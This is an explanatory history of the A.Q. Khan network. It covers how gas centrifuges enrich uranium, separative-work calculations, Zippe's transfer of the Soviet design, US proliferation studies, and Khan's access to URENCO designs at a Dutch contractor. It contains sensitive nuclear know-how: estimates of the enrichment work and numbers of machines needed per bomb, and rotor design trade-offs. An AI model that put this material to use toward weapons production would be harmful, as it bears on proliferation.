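# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of weapons know-how by individual engineers

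## What a gas centrifuge does, and what its builders must know

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory. FDO was a contractor to the Dutch partner in URENCO, the uranium enrichment consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded in 1971. While at FDO, Khan copied designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes in gas form. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how he went home and used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that produced the enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. Later he and a loose group of suppliers and middlemen, known as the A.Q. Khan network, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

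Khan could carry some of what Pakistan needed for a bomb in his luggage, but a good deal of it would not fit. The difference matters for any guarded technology that a few employees understand well, which now includes the training of frontier AI models. Telling the two apart requires knowing roughly what a gas centrifuge does.

### Separating two kinds of uranium

Natural uranium is a mix of two isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus readily splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 captures too many neutrons to keep such a reaction going, so a bomb maker has to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains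 in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a bomb becomes possible in theory at around 20%, though it would need so much uranium that it would hardly be practical. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapon designers prefer more than 90%, while most power reactors run on about 5%.

The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so the usual methods sort them by weight, which differs by only three parts in 238. The first step is to combine the uranium with fluorine to make a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Fluorine is convenient because it has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium, as Scott Kemp pointed out to his students at MIT in 2025.

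The gas goes into a hollow cylinder, the rotor, which spins very fast inside a vacuum. The spin presses the gas against the wall and presses the heavier molecules a little harder, so the gas near the wall is slightly poorer in uranium-235 and the gas nearer the axis slightly richer. Designers multiply this tiny effect by making the gas circulate, one way along the wall and the other way nearer the middle. The two streams exchange molecules all along the rotor, and the light isotope collects towards one end and the heavy one towards the other. Kemp compares this to a distillation column, in which each level starts from the slightly purer mixture that the level below produced. One pipe draws off the enriched gas (the product) and another the depleted gas (the tails).

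A faster rotor pushes heavy and light molecules further apart, and a longer one gives the two streams more distance over which to exchange them. The physicist Paul Dirac derived a theoretical limit on output that is proportional to the rotor's length and to the fourth power of its wall speed. Wood and colleagues put the real dependence on speed nearer to the square, so doubling the speed still roughly quadruples the output, while doubling the length only doubles it.

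Higher speed and greater length both cause problems. Past a certain speed the rotor breaks apart, and that speed depends on how strong its material is for its weight. A long tube also has natural frequencies at which it bends, and if it spins at one of them, the bending builds up and may wreck the machine. A subcritical rotor is short enough to stay below the first of these resonances. A supercritical rotor is longer and has to pass through at least one each time it speeds up or slows down.

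### Cascades and separative work

A single centrifuge cannot enrich uranium to anywhere near weapons grade, and it handles very little gas, so operators pipe many together in a cascade. Machines in series raise the enrichment, with each stage taking the product of the one before, and machines in parallel raise the flow. Each stage's tails are still useful to an earlier stage, so they return there to be processed again. Centrifuges are a political problem because, as *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, explains, a plant for reactor fuel and a plant for bombs can use exactly the same machines and differ only in their piping.

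The measure of the work is the separative work unit, or SWU. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, from 2009, likens a plant's capacity to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water a long way. In the same way a plant can enrich much uranium slightly or a little uranium greatly. The exact definition is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

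where P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste (the tails) and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. V, the "value function", is zero for an even mix of the two isotopes and grows as the mix approaches purity in either direction. The formula therefore compares how well sorted the uranium is afterwards with how well sorted it was before.

By Holdren's figures, enriching uranium to the 5% used in reactor fuel takes 71% of the work needed to enrich it to 93%.

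### How many machines for one bomb

Holdren starts from natural uranium at 0.7%, aims for 93% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Each kilogram of product then takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and 202 SWU, and the formula above, worked by hand, agrees. An implosion weapon, the more efficient kind, needs something like 25 kilograms. That makes 5,050 SWU. (A cruder gun-type bomb needs about twice as much.)

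FAS estimated 6,400 SWU for a simple bomb with 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. That is 230 SWU per kilogram, more than Holdren's figure even though the uranium is less pure. The difference is probably due to the tails. If they contain only 0.2% uranium-235, the formula gives 229 SWU per kilogram, because extracting more uranium-235 from the same feed takes extra work. So 5,000 SWU is still a reasonable round number, but a different choice of tails can add a thousand or so.

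The yearly output of an early machine is much less settled. Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P-1 and the P-2, derived from URENCO designs, and Iran's oldest machines are P-1s. *More Fun With SWU*, a 2006 post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, calculated their output from the plans of Iran's atomic energy chief, under which 48,000 machines would make 30,000 kilograms of 3.5% uranium a year. At 3.64 SWU per kilogram, that is 2.3 SWU per machine a year. Estimates of their actual output are lower.

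| Machine | SWU a year | Estimate from | Machines needed for 5,050 SWU in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's first type, from inspectors' reports | about 0.5 | FAS | about 10,100 |
| Iran's oldest type | 0.8 to 1 | Holdren | 5,050 to 6,300 |
| The same type, from Iran's stated plans | 2.3 | Arms Control Wonk | about 2,200 |
| P-2 | 5 | Arms Control Wonk | about 1,010 |

A fair estimate is around 5,000 early machines for one bomb a year, or fewer than half that many if they had performed as Iran's officials planned. Owning the right machine was evidently not enough to get its full output. The blog mentions impure gas as one possible cause of the low output.

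Far smaller numbers of centrifuges are often quoted. Kemp told his class that roughly 2,500 centrifuges, in a building the size of a school gymnasium, could match the enrichment plant that the United States built in the Second World War, which covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and could produce enough material for 20 weapons a year. Each centrifuge would have to deliver about 40 SWU a year, which is right for a modern URENCO machine but far more than any machine Khan had to copy or sell could deliver.

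### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in the hands

The physics so far is in textbooks, but building several thousand working machines also takes other kinds of knowledge. The standard division of knowledge into explicit and tacit comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two Edinburgh researchers who interviewed American weapons designers. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and send it without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so no document fully conveys it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. The idea goes back to the chemist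 Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) traces its history from Polanyi onward.

The bracket in the second definition covers both skills that are hard to write down and skills that are tacit only because nobody thought to mention them. Carrigan describes Iranian centrifuges that kept going out of balance and, in the words of the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, "turned to powder". The engineers had plenty of information on how to build the machines, but they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts. They could then have explained the problem to anyone else in one sentence.

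The boundary also moves over time. In the 1930s physicists elsewhere struggled to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the published papers of the Berkeley group that had invented it. When Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Today a factory can buy an accelerator. Dennis describes the same change in PCR, the method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later laboratories could order a machine that did the skilled work. Buyers of such equipment benefit from much of other people's practical skill without having to hire them.

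### What a programme needs, and how it travels

A carrier is a person who takes sensitive know-how from one organisation or country to another. How much a carrier can contribute to a centrifuge programme varies a good deal from item to item.

- Drawings go in the suitcase, with the reports and parts lists. They copy without loss and they keep. A 1960 report by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had developed centrifuges as a Soviet prisoner, was still of use to Iraqi scientists decades later.
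- Supplier contacts are partly paper. A list of firms fits in the suitcase, but knowing who will fill an odd order without many questions, and being someone they will deal with, stays in the head.
- Materials do not travel this way at all, beyond a sample or two, and neither does equipment. FAS lists high-strength materials, precision machine tools, special power supplies and test instruments, and the plant also needs uranium hexafluoride to run on. The programme has to buy these or make them. Many are unusual enough for governments to watch the trade.
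- Workshop skill is in the head and hands, but it matters whose. An engineer brings his own, while the machinists and assemblers he worked with keep theirs. A small group can build up a surprising amount from nothing: Kemp compares the engineering of a centrifuge to three or four doctoral dissertations, and cites an Australian team of never more than six people, with no experience in the relevant fields, who had a working technology after about six years.
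- Plant operation travels in the head of somebody who has run a plant, and otherwise not at all. Making a machine work and making it last are separate achievements. Japan built a large enrichment capacity and, by Kemp's account, almost all of it broke after a while.
- Management hardly travels. One person may have the talent for it, but the budget, the staff and the political protection have to exist at the other end. Dennis calls the choice of Leslie Groves to run the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, an inspired one, because Groves had built the Pentagon and knew how to assemble people and materials on that scale. Groves also had the US government behind him.

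Not all the knowledge in an engineer's head is tacit, since an engineer can memorise a drawing. Engineers can also write a fair amount of their judgement in a notebook. But a border guard can find the notebook, and the buyer can ask the engineer about things it does not cover.

A recipient also needs absorptive capacity, the ability to use what it receives, which depends on its staff, industry and management. Dennis observes that newcomers to bomb-making may not know how to build a bomb, but they need both explicit and tacit knowledge in prerequisite fields such as metallurgy and experimental physics. Iraq was among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment, but Mackenzie and Spinardi write that it still needed time to learn to run what it had bought. By its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, it had not solved all the problems of producing the material for a bomb. Scholars disagree about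 how much a lack of absorptive capacity holds a programme back. Dennis expects a shortage of tacit knowledge to delay a programme and make it more expensive without stopping it. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons.

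## 1945–1971: captured engineers bring the centrifuge to the West

The URENCO centrifuges that Khan copied descended from a machine that German, Austrian and Soviet engineers developed in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Gernot Zippe, the Austrian whose 1960 report Iraqi scientists later used, brought the design to the West in 1956. He had to rely on memory because the Soviet authorities had kept his notes, which makes him a useful comparison for Khan, who had drawings.

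### The prisoners' machine

American physicists had tried centrifuges first. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated chlorine isotopes with one in 1934, and the Manhattan Project asked him to do the same for uranium. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1941 the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the rival method, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. But friction in the bearings and oil seals of Beams's design wasted kilowatts of power and heated the gas. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes a test machine that ran for about three months before an oil leak wrecked it in December 1943. The project dropped centrifuges three weeks later. Diffusion worked, and after the war the Americans saw little reason to try centrifuges again.

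Soviet centrifuge work also began during the war. *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch*, a history of that institute's part in the Soviet atomic project, dates it to 1943, under the physicist Isaac Kikoin. In 1945 Soviet officials collected scientists from occupied Germany and settled some of them in a former hotel at Sinop, on the Black Sea. The officials then searched the prisoner-of-war camps for technicians to assist the scientists, according to returning scientists interviewed for the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). Zippe came to Sinop from one of these camps in 1946. He had studied physics in Vienna and then served in the Luftwaffe as a flight instructor and a researcher on radar and propellers, according to William Broad's *New York Times* article *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* (2004). At Sinop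 he took charge of the rotor experiments under Max Steenbeck, the German physicist who led the centrifuge group.

Progress was slow at first. One returned prisoner, probably a machinist, told the CIA that a colleague at the institute had not expected the centrifuge ever to work on an industrial scale. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes his interview. By the early 1950s, however, the group had a short, subcritical machine that ran reliably. A magnetic field turned the rotor, which spun on the tip of a needle with very little friction, and loose supports let it settle around its own centre of mass. Most of these ideas dated from around 1900.

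Credit for the centrifuge is disputed. Wellerstein credits Steenbeck with the ideas and Zippe with carrying them out. Russian accounts credit Kikoin and the engineer Evgeni Kamenev with important parts of the design, call the machine the Kamenev centrifuge, and limit Zippe's role to building prototypes for two years from 1953. Soviet officials could hardly correct Zippe's account at the time because the project was secret.

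### From memory to a working copy

As a precaution, the Soviet authorities removed the Germans at Sinop and its sister institute from secret work in autumn 1952 and sent the first group home only in March 1955, after what the CIA called a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. Zippe's own break was shorter, if the Russian dates are right. Such a delay works if the knowledge becomes outdated, but Western centrifuge builders had not caught up, so Zippe's knowledge was still useful.

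Since the late 1940s, British and American intelligence had run a programme called DRAGON, described by the National Security Archive, to identify German scientists in the Soviet nuclear project and find out when they would return. Finding Zippe still took some luck. By Kemp's account, an American naval intelligence officer met him in Germany in 1956 only because Zippe had been unable to get a train ticket home to Austria. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington in 1957 on a false passport, as "Dr Schubert", and questioned him for a day in a hotel. It then arranged for the University of Virginia to pay him $10,000 to copy the Soviet centrifuge. He arrived in August 1958 and had a copy running in less than a year.

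Zippe was also working with Degussa, a West German company. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2004 that Degussa, the university, the AEC and the German atomic ministry exchanged information during his stay.

*The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003) gives the Virginia machine's output as 0.45 SWU a year, less than half that of the largest wartime model. But the wartime model needed a steam turbine, whereas Zippe's drew less than ten watts and could pass gas to its neighbours without external pumps, so linking large numbers of them looked practical. His progress reports from Virginia were unclassified and included photographs and diagrams. The best known, the "Zippe Report", circulated widely. It is usually dated 1960, though Waters puts it in 1959.

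The transfer went so well partly because Zippe had spent years doing hands-on work. Steenbeck, whom the leader of the Dutch centrifuge programme regarded as the "brains" of the Soviet work, went to East Germany, but the West got Zippe, who had built and tested the rotors, and did not need Steenbeck as well. Beams's laboratory could also make immediate use of what Zippe told it, because it had been spinning rotors in a vacuum for more than twenty years and had struggled with the same problems he had solved.

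The centrifuge was also simple. Wellerstein says that it contained no real secret and used no special materials, and he reports Kemp's view that the Manhattan Project could have built one. That may be right, but Beams failed to find the design even with money, talent and a war to win. An engineer who carries know-how is most valuable when a simple solution takes years to find but only a day to explain.

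In November 1960, after Zippe's two years in Virginia had ended, the Union Carbide company, which ran the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, began building a cascade based on his design. Within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and was running a cascade at 80% efficiency. The team had Zippe's results and a proven design to copy, and Oak Ridge had long experience of handling uranium gas. With that experience, the team could evidently learn much of what it needed from the written record, without Zippe there in person.

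Zippe could not have brought the cascade with him. He later said that he had run six machines together in an endurance test in the Soviet Union, which is much less than operating a plant. He also did not bring the stronger rotor materials that American missile programmes had produced. With those materials and seven years of further development, the Americans raised the output of a single machine to 30 SWU a year, according to Kemp's figures.

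### How easily could a poor country hide a plant?

The AEC saw the danger before Union Carbide had built anything. At a briefing in February 1960, its research director told officials from the CIA, the White House and other departments that about 20 countries could master the technology, and that a fairly cheap plant could make enough HEU for ten weapons a year. Burr (2015) published the record of the briefing in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. In February 1960 the AEC also asked Union Carbide whether a country with no known weapons programme could build a small plant, openly or in secret.

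Levin, Hatch and Von Halle delivered *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (1960) on 26 February, 11 days after the AEC's first letter went out. In the covering letter, their company disclaimed any special ability to judge foreign industry. They took American costs and timetables for a plant making 50 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for at least one bomb, and adjusted them for other countries using an index based on each country's consumption of steel and electricity, in total and per head.

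The index divided countries into three classes. Class X, such as West Germany and Sweden, could build the plant unaided and hide it. Class Y, such as Brazil and Israel, would have to import some of the equipment but could probably disguise its purpose. Class Z, such as Egypt and Cuba, would have to buy finished centrifuges and almost everything else, and would need foreign scientists and engineers to help build and run the plant. The building would cover half an acre at most and use no more than about three megawatts. A class Z country would pay around $62 million if it used the best German machine of the day, or $13 million if it used an improved version of Zippe's that was expected to exist in three years.

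The study's best-known line is that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. That line comes from the introduction, which summarizes earlier work on the general problem. But the study itself concluded that a class Z country could not build a completely secret plant alone, and would find one hard to hide even with a class X partner.

The cheaper plant also rested on a hopeful guess. It needed 1,200 machines producing 7.2 SWU a year each. A country that copied Zippe's machine as it stood, at 0.45 SWU, would have needed about 19,000. Three years later the best American machine in Kemp's list was producing 2.4 SWU, so even Oak Ridge missed the forecast. The authors were franker about cascades. Nobody, as far as they knew, had successfully run even two connected centrifuges. (Waters mentions a wartime test with two, but that was hardly a plant.)

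By 1964 Union Carbide had run its own cascade, and *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) revised the estimates. Censors removed the new figures from the released study but left them in a summary for the White House, which the National Security Archive also published.

| Class of country, with examples from 1964 | Years needed, 1960 estimate | Years needed, 1964, without American know-how | Years needed, 1964, with it |
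|---|---|---|---|
| X: West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Y: Brazil, India, Israel | 6.5 | about 9 | about 7 |
| Z: Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8, with foreign advisers and equipment | could not do it | about 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The estimates for unaided work grew longer once the company had some practical experience. Knowing what the Americans had done would save an industrial country about three years and a middling one about two. A class Z country would need foreign help to build a plant at all, and the authors thought that help had to include people and equipment as well as information. These were forecasts by a handful of engineers, who had no real case to check them against until Pakistan, which they had put in class Z, provided one.

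### Making the centrifuge secret

The United States had already tried to stop one transfer. In 1954 Brazil sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges from the physicist Wilhelm Groth, and asked to buy three machines. The occupation authorities refused at Washington's urging, but the Germans sold Brazil the machines after the occupation ended.

The sale came up at a closed hearing in Congress in August 1960. Senator Albert Gore Sr asked whether Brazil was incapable of reproducing what it had bought. Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, said it was, for "lack of knowledge", and that he wanted the Germans to stop exporting that knowledge. Yet John McCone, the AEC's chairman, joked at the same hearing that the technology might be within the capacity of "a group of Chicago gangsters".

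The West Germans had the most advanced programme in the West and did their research in the open, which was a problem for Marshall. In July 1960 American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London to propose classifying all new work. The Germans were nervous because their country had renounced nuclear weapons and secret research would look like a bomb project. They agreed but insisted that the talks stay confidential. Within weeks somebody leaked them to a trade journal, and in October the story put the centrifuge on the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Time's *Atoms at Retail* warned that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have a bomb.

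Bonn went ahead that month and the Dutch followed in early 1961, completing what officials called a gentlemen's agreement. Streefland's *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962* (2017) records that both countries based their rules on an American classification guide. The guide covered cascades, plants and improved machines, but it could not protect what was already in print, which the British thought might be enough to build an inefficient plant. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, was more hopeful. He told the Americans that the Germans had published a good deal of theory but not the practical know-how, which might be the part worth guarding. McCone doubted that anyone could keep the secret for long but thought it "worth trying".

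The United States kept its centrifuge work tightly secret. By the end of 1966 only about 500 or 600 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But Wellerstein points out that the key advances had come from foreigners working abroad, who were not bound by American rules. Zippe had to choose between becoming an American citizen and giving up his research in the United States. He returned to Europe and spent the 1960s improving the centrifuge. An AEC task force reported around January 1967 that the restrictions were worth keeping, although it could not rule out "significant progress" by a country that had only unclassified information.

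Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to combine their centrifuge programmes on 4 March 1970, when they signed the Treaty of Almelo, named after the Dutch town where they would build a plant. Their industrial partners founded URENCO in 1971. The treaty set up a joint committee of the three governments to oversee the collaboration and bound them to common rules on security and classification. They also promised not to let the technology help any non-nuclear state acquire a bomb. The anti-nuclear group WISE records that about 50 people protested in Almelo five days after the signing, and that a youth camp of 2,500 people there in May took up the slogan "No A-bomb via Almelo". The partners shared designs across borders, and some of the designs went to outside contractors, one of which hired Khan in 1972.

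## 1972–1975: Khan at a Dutch contractor

Khan came to centrifuges through an ordinary job. He was born in Bhopal, in British India, moved to Pakistan in 1952, and left for Europe in 1961. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he went from West Berlin to Delft in the Netherlands, where he earned an engineering degree in 1967, and then to Leuven in Belgium, where he finished a doctorate in 1972. During these years he married Hendrina Reterink, a Dutch speaker who had grown up in Africa, and became close friends with Henk Slebos, a fellow student at Delft. FDO hired him in May 1972 on the recommendation of his Leuven professor.

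### A muddle over clearance

Khan's task at FDO was to help strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), URENCO's Dutch partner. Within a week of starting, he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo. According to Laufer, he had no official clearance for the plant but returned many times with his employers' consent.

Khan's security clearance was also handled badly. *Part 1: the Khan Affair (1972-1979)*, a post on the Nonproliferation Archive website, summarises a British government file on the case. According to the file, FDO hired Khan to handle documents classified up to "secret", and because of a misunderstanding it gave him secret URENCO papers when he was cleared only for "restricted", a lower grade. Elsewhere, the same file lists him as cleared for "secret". Either the Dutch raised his clearance afterwards to fit the work he was already doing, or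 the British never got a clear account. Nobody told URENCO's joint committee about him, although it had to approve any employee from outside the three member countries. A security officer had to retire over the omission.

The Netherlands classified new centrifuge work in 1961, more than ten years before Khan arrived. In 2006 the economic affairs minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, wrongly told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s, and asked members to judge the affair by the standards of its time.

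Even a correct clearance would not have helped much, because officials had designed vetting to decide who could read classified papers. They assumed that anyone who passed could also see material useful to a bomb programme, and nobody checked for that separately. Pakistan may also not have looked like a country that wanted a bomb.

### Sixteen days and a kitchen-table translation

In late 1974 UCN had Khan translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, which were more advanced than the Dutch machines. Laufer writes that Khan had the papers to himself for 16 days. The British file has the same figure and also records that he spent several days in a part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box". Someone saw him in the production area carrying a writing pad.

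He also worked on the 4M, a newer Dutch design. This became public only in 2005, when the Dutch investigative radio programme VPRO Argos obtained a secret government report from July 1979 and published its findings as *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe*. FDO needed English translations of some reports on how to manufacture certain parts. Khan volunteered his wife as translator and took the reports home, although some were marked "confidential". FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later drew up a list of the reports that "Mr or Mrs Khan" had translated.

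A handwritten list of Khan's assignments also survives. It includes the translations, which date from 1975, and research on metals, the centrifuge's drive and welds in the pipes that connect a cascade. Slebos, who visited Khan for the welding work, was by then commercial director of a metalworking firm that supplied UCN (Slijper 2007, *Project Butter Factory*).

Khan had worked on some of the problems himself and would have understood much of what he read in other people's papers. But the assignments Argos quotes are all about materials, joints and production methods, and gave him no practice in running a cascade.

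### The letter to Bhutto

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Slijper mentions two letters that year, and by some accounts the first, in August, went unanswered. According to the same accounts, Khan met Bhutto in Islamabad in December, and officials then advised him to stay in the Netherlands and learn more.

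The Dutch gave Khan some of his best material after he had offered his services to Pakistan. He translated the German documents in late 1974 and took on the 4M reports from 1975.

Pakistan was also trying to buy centrifuge equipment before Khan left. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for inverters, the electrical equipment that controls centrifuge motors. Laufer notes that many later purchases came from Dutch firms Khan knew. It seems likely that he was passing on suppliers' names while still working at FDO.

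That October he went to Nuclex, a nuclear trade fair in Basel, where he reportedly asked suspicious questions and, according to Slebos's boss, met Slebos. The same month FDO moved him off centrifuge work. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, told the Tweede Kamer in 2006 that a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had asked for the move. A limited inquiry then found no reason for further action, and Khan kept a job at FDO.

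Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975. Some sources put his departure in 1976, probably because FDO thought he was going on holiday. FDO's former lawyer remembered it that way decades later, and Argos reports that Khan was formally employed until March 1976.

### What was in the luggage

According to Laufer, Khan took copied blueprints for centrifuges and other components, along with contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The official papers support some of these claims better than others.

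| What Khan took | Evidence in government files of 1976–1980 | Evidence in later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| German G-1 and G-2 designs | 16 days of translation work, in the British file | Copied blueprints (Laufer); the P-2's resemblance to the G-2 (Slijper) |
| 4M production reports | A list of the reports, and a statement that he took them home | 4M know-how in Iran and Libya (VPRO Argos) |
| Supplier contacts | Little: the public report of 1980 mentions only "sensitive knowledge" | Nearly 100 firms (Laufer); contacts and knowledge of suppliers (Brinkhorst) |
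| His own experience | FDO's list of his assignments | None needed |

The files document what Khan saw well but are only weak evidence of what he kept. The Bos working group, made up of officials from several ministries, wrote the 1979 report. In the version that parliament received in 1980, quoted by the website Kernenergie in Nederland, the group could not prove that Khan had deliberately kept secret data or handed it to a foreign power, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time. This version left out the 4M. The government did not release the original, now available as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), until December 2005.

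A month later Brinkhorst told the Dutch lower house that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of URENCO's suppliers. The MP Farah Karimi asked how he knew, since international inspectors had found blueprints in Iran that were said to match the Dutch ones. Brinkhorst replied that no sign of stolen blueprints had turned up since 1979.

It is hard to believe that the drawings stayed in the Netherlands. Zippe had worked from memory, but he had years of hands-on experience, whereas Khan had 16 days with the German documents. If Pakistan's machines resemble URENCO's as closely as people who have studied them report, Khan must have had something on paper. Those people disagree about which designs he used. Laufer derives the P-1 from the German G-1, while Slijper derives it mainly from older Dutch models, perhaps with elements of the 4M. Brinkhorst's government also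 had an obvious reason to prefer the version in which the drawings never left the country.

Khan did not have all the information he needed, so from Pakistan he wrote to former colleagues and sent intermediaries to ask them for more. In mid-1977 he asked one of them for photographs of things that Dutch law treated as state secrets. He would probably not have taken that risk if he had had a complete set of drawings. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a campaign group's collection of released documents, lists some of these letters among the annexes to the Bos report.

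### When did he become a spy?

Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects. Slijper reports that Slebos claimed Khan had told him about regular contact with Dutch intelligence officials. If both accounts are right, the authorities suspected Khan almost from the start and let him carry on.

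British officials, by contrast, saw no grounds for thinking that Khan had collected information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, and the first concerns in their file date from 1975. *Part 1* concludes that Khan found himself surrounded by sensitive technology almost by accident and that the Netherlands was "in good part responsible". FDO had given him papers he should never have seen and let him take them home in the evenings.

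As partners in URENCO, the British had an interest in blaming another country for the failure. Hansard (1979) records a minister telling the House of Commons that Britain had raised "the Khan incident" with its partners that year. The post warns that it rests on this one file and that other records may change its account.

The case that Khan was already a spy in 1972 is weaker. If Pakistan had placed him at FDO, he would not have needed to introduce himself to its prime minister by letter two years later. His nosiness about other people's projects is also weak evidence, since plenty of ambitious engineers are nosy. And if Dutch intelligence was watching him all along, it is odd that he got the German documents, unless someone wanted him to have them, and there is no evidence of that.

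The most plausible account is that Khan took a job, changed his mind about its purpose after the Indian test, and spent his last 15 months at FDO collecting information for a customer. "By accident" fairly describes how he got into FDO, but not what he did there from September 1974.

If that is right, there was nothing yet for better vetting to find in 1972. A second review, after May 1974, of the one Pakistani citizen with access to the designs might have done more good. *Part 1* counts the lack of such a review among the main Dutch failures.

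### Frits Veerman's warnings

The colleague who received the 1977 letter was Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. Veerman told officials that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and said he had more than once turned down a free ticket to Pakistan.

Whether Veerman could have stopped Khan if anyone had listened, as is often claimed, depends on when he gave his warnings. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) reconstructs the dates most fully. In 1975 Veerman twice rang FDO's parent company without giving his name and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well. In September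 1976, nine months after Khan had left, he gave a detailed account to the parent company's management and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service.

Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. The anonymous calls partly support his account, but a secretary who received an anonymous tip, possibly without a name, had little to act on. Dirk van Delft, who wrote *Splijtstof*, a book about the case, sympathises with Veerman but doubts that taking him seriously would have stopped Khan, though he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have.

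FDO's later behaviour is much harder to excuse. Veerman showed a director the letter in which Khan asked for secret photographs. By Veerman's account, the director wanted him to hand it over, said it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The following year he gave his correspondence with Khan to the BVD.

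In 1986 the national ombudsman rejected his complaint against the BVD. The Dutch Socialist Party later took up his case, and its *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (SP, 2016) called for an inquiry into his treatment. In July 2020, more than forty years after he lost his job, the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority became the first official body to recognise him as a whistleblower. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren (2020), told parliament that the Authority found it plausible that his warnings had led first to a change in his duties and then to his dismissal.

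That finding covered only FDO, because the Authority had no power to examine the government. Veerman also accused the state of intimidating him, and the ministry looked into this after interviewing him in October 2020. He remembered about 30 interrogations by the BVD and the police. The security service's archive contained records of three conversations with the BVD, and a police report from 1980 mentions three or four visits. The ministry found no sign of threats or illegal searches, but much of the paperwork from the time no longer exists. Veerman's memory was also unreliable by then, as his son conceded to Van Delft. But the ministry was responsible for the service it was investigating, so its finding deserves some caution.

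Veerman died in February 2021, before the inquiry finished. In January 2022 Ollongren signed the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's decision on his complaint, the *Beslissing op klacht*. She ruled the complaint unfounded and refused compensation, but praised him for doing his civic duty and called the effect on his life tragic.

### The American requests

In August 2005, former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers told Argos why, by his account, nobody had arrested Khan. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), Lubbers discussed Khan with American officials in 1975, when he was economic affairs minister, and they suggested that blocking Khan's access to URENCO would be enough. He said he raised the case again as prime minister in the mid-1980s, but the Americans still wanted no action because the CIA hoped to learn more by watching Khan.

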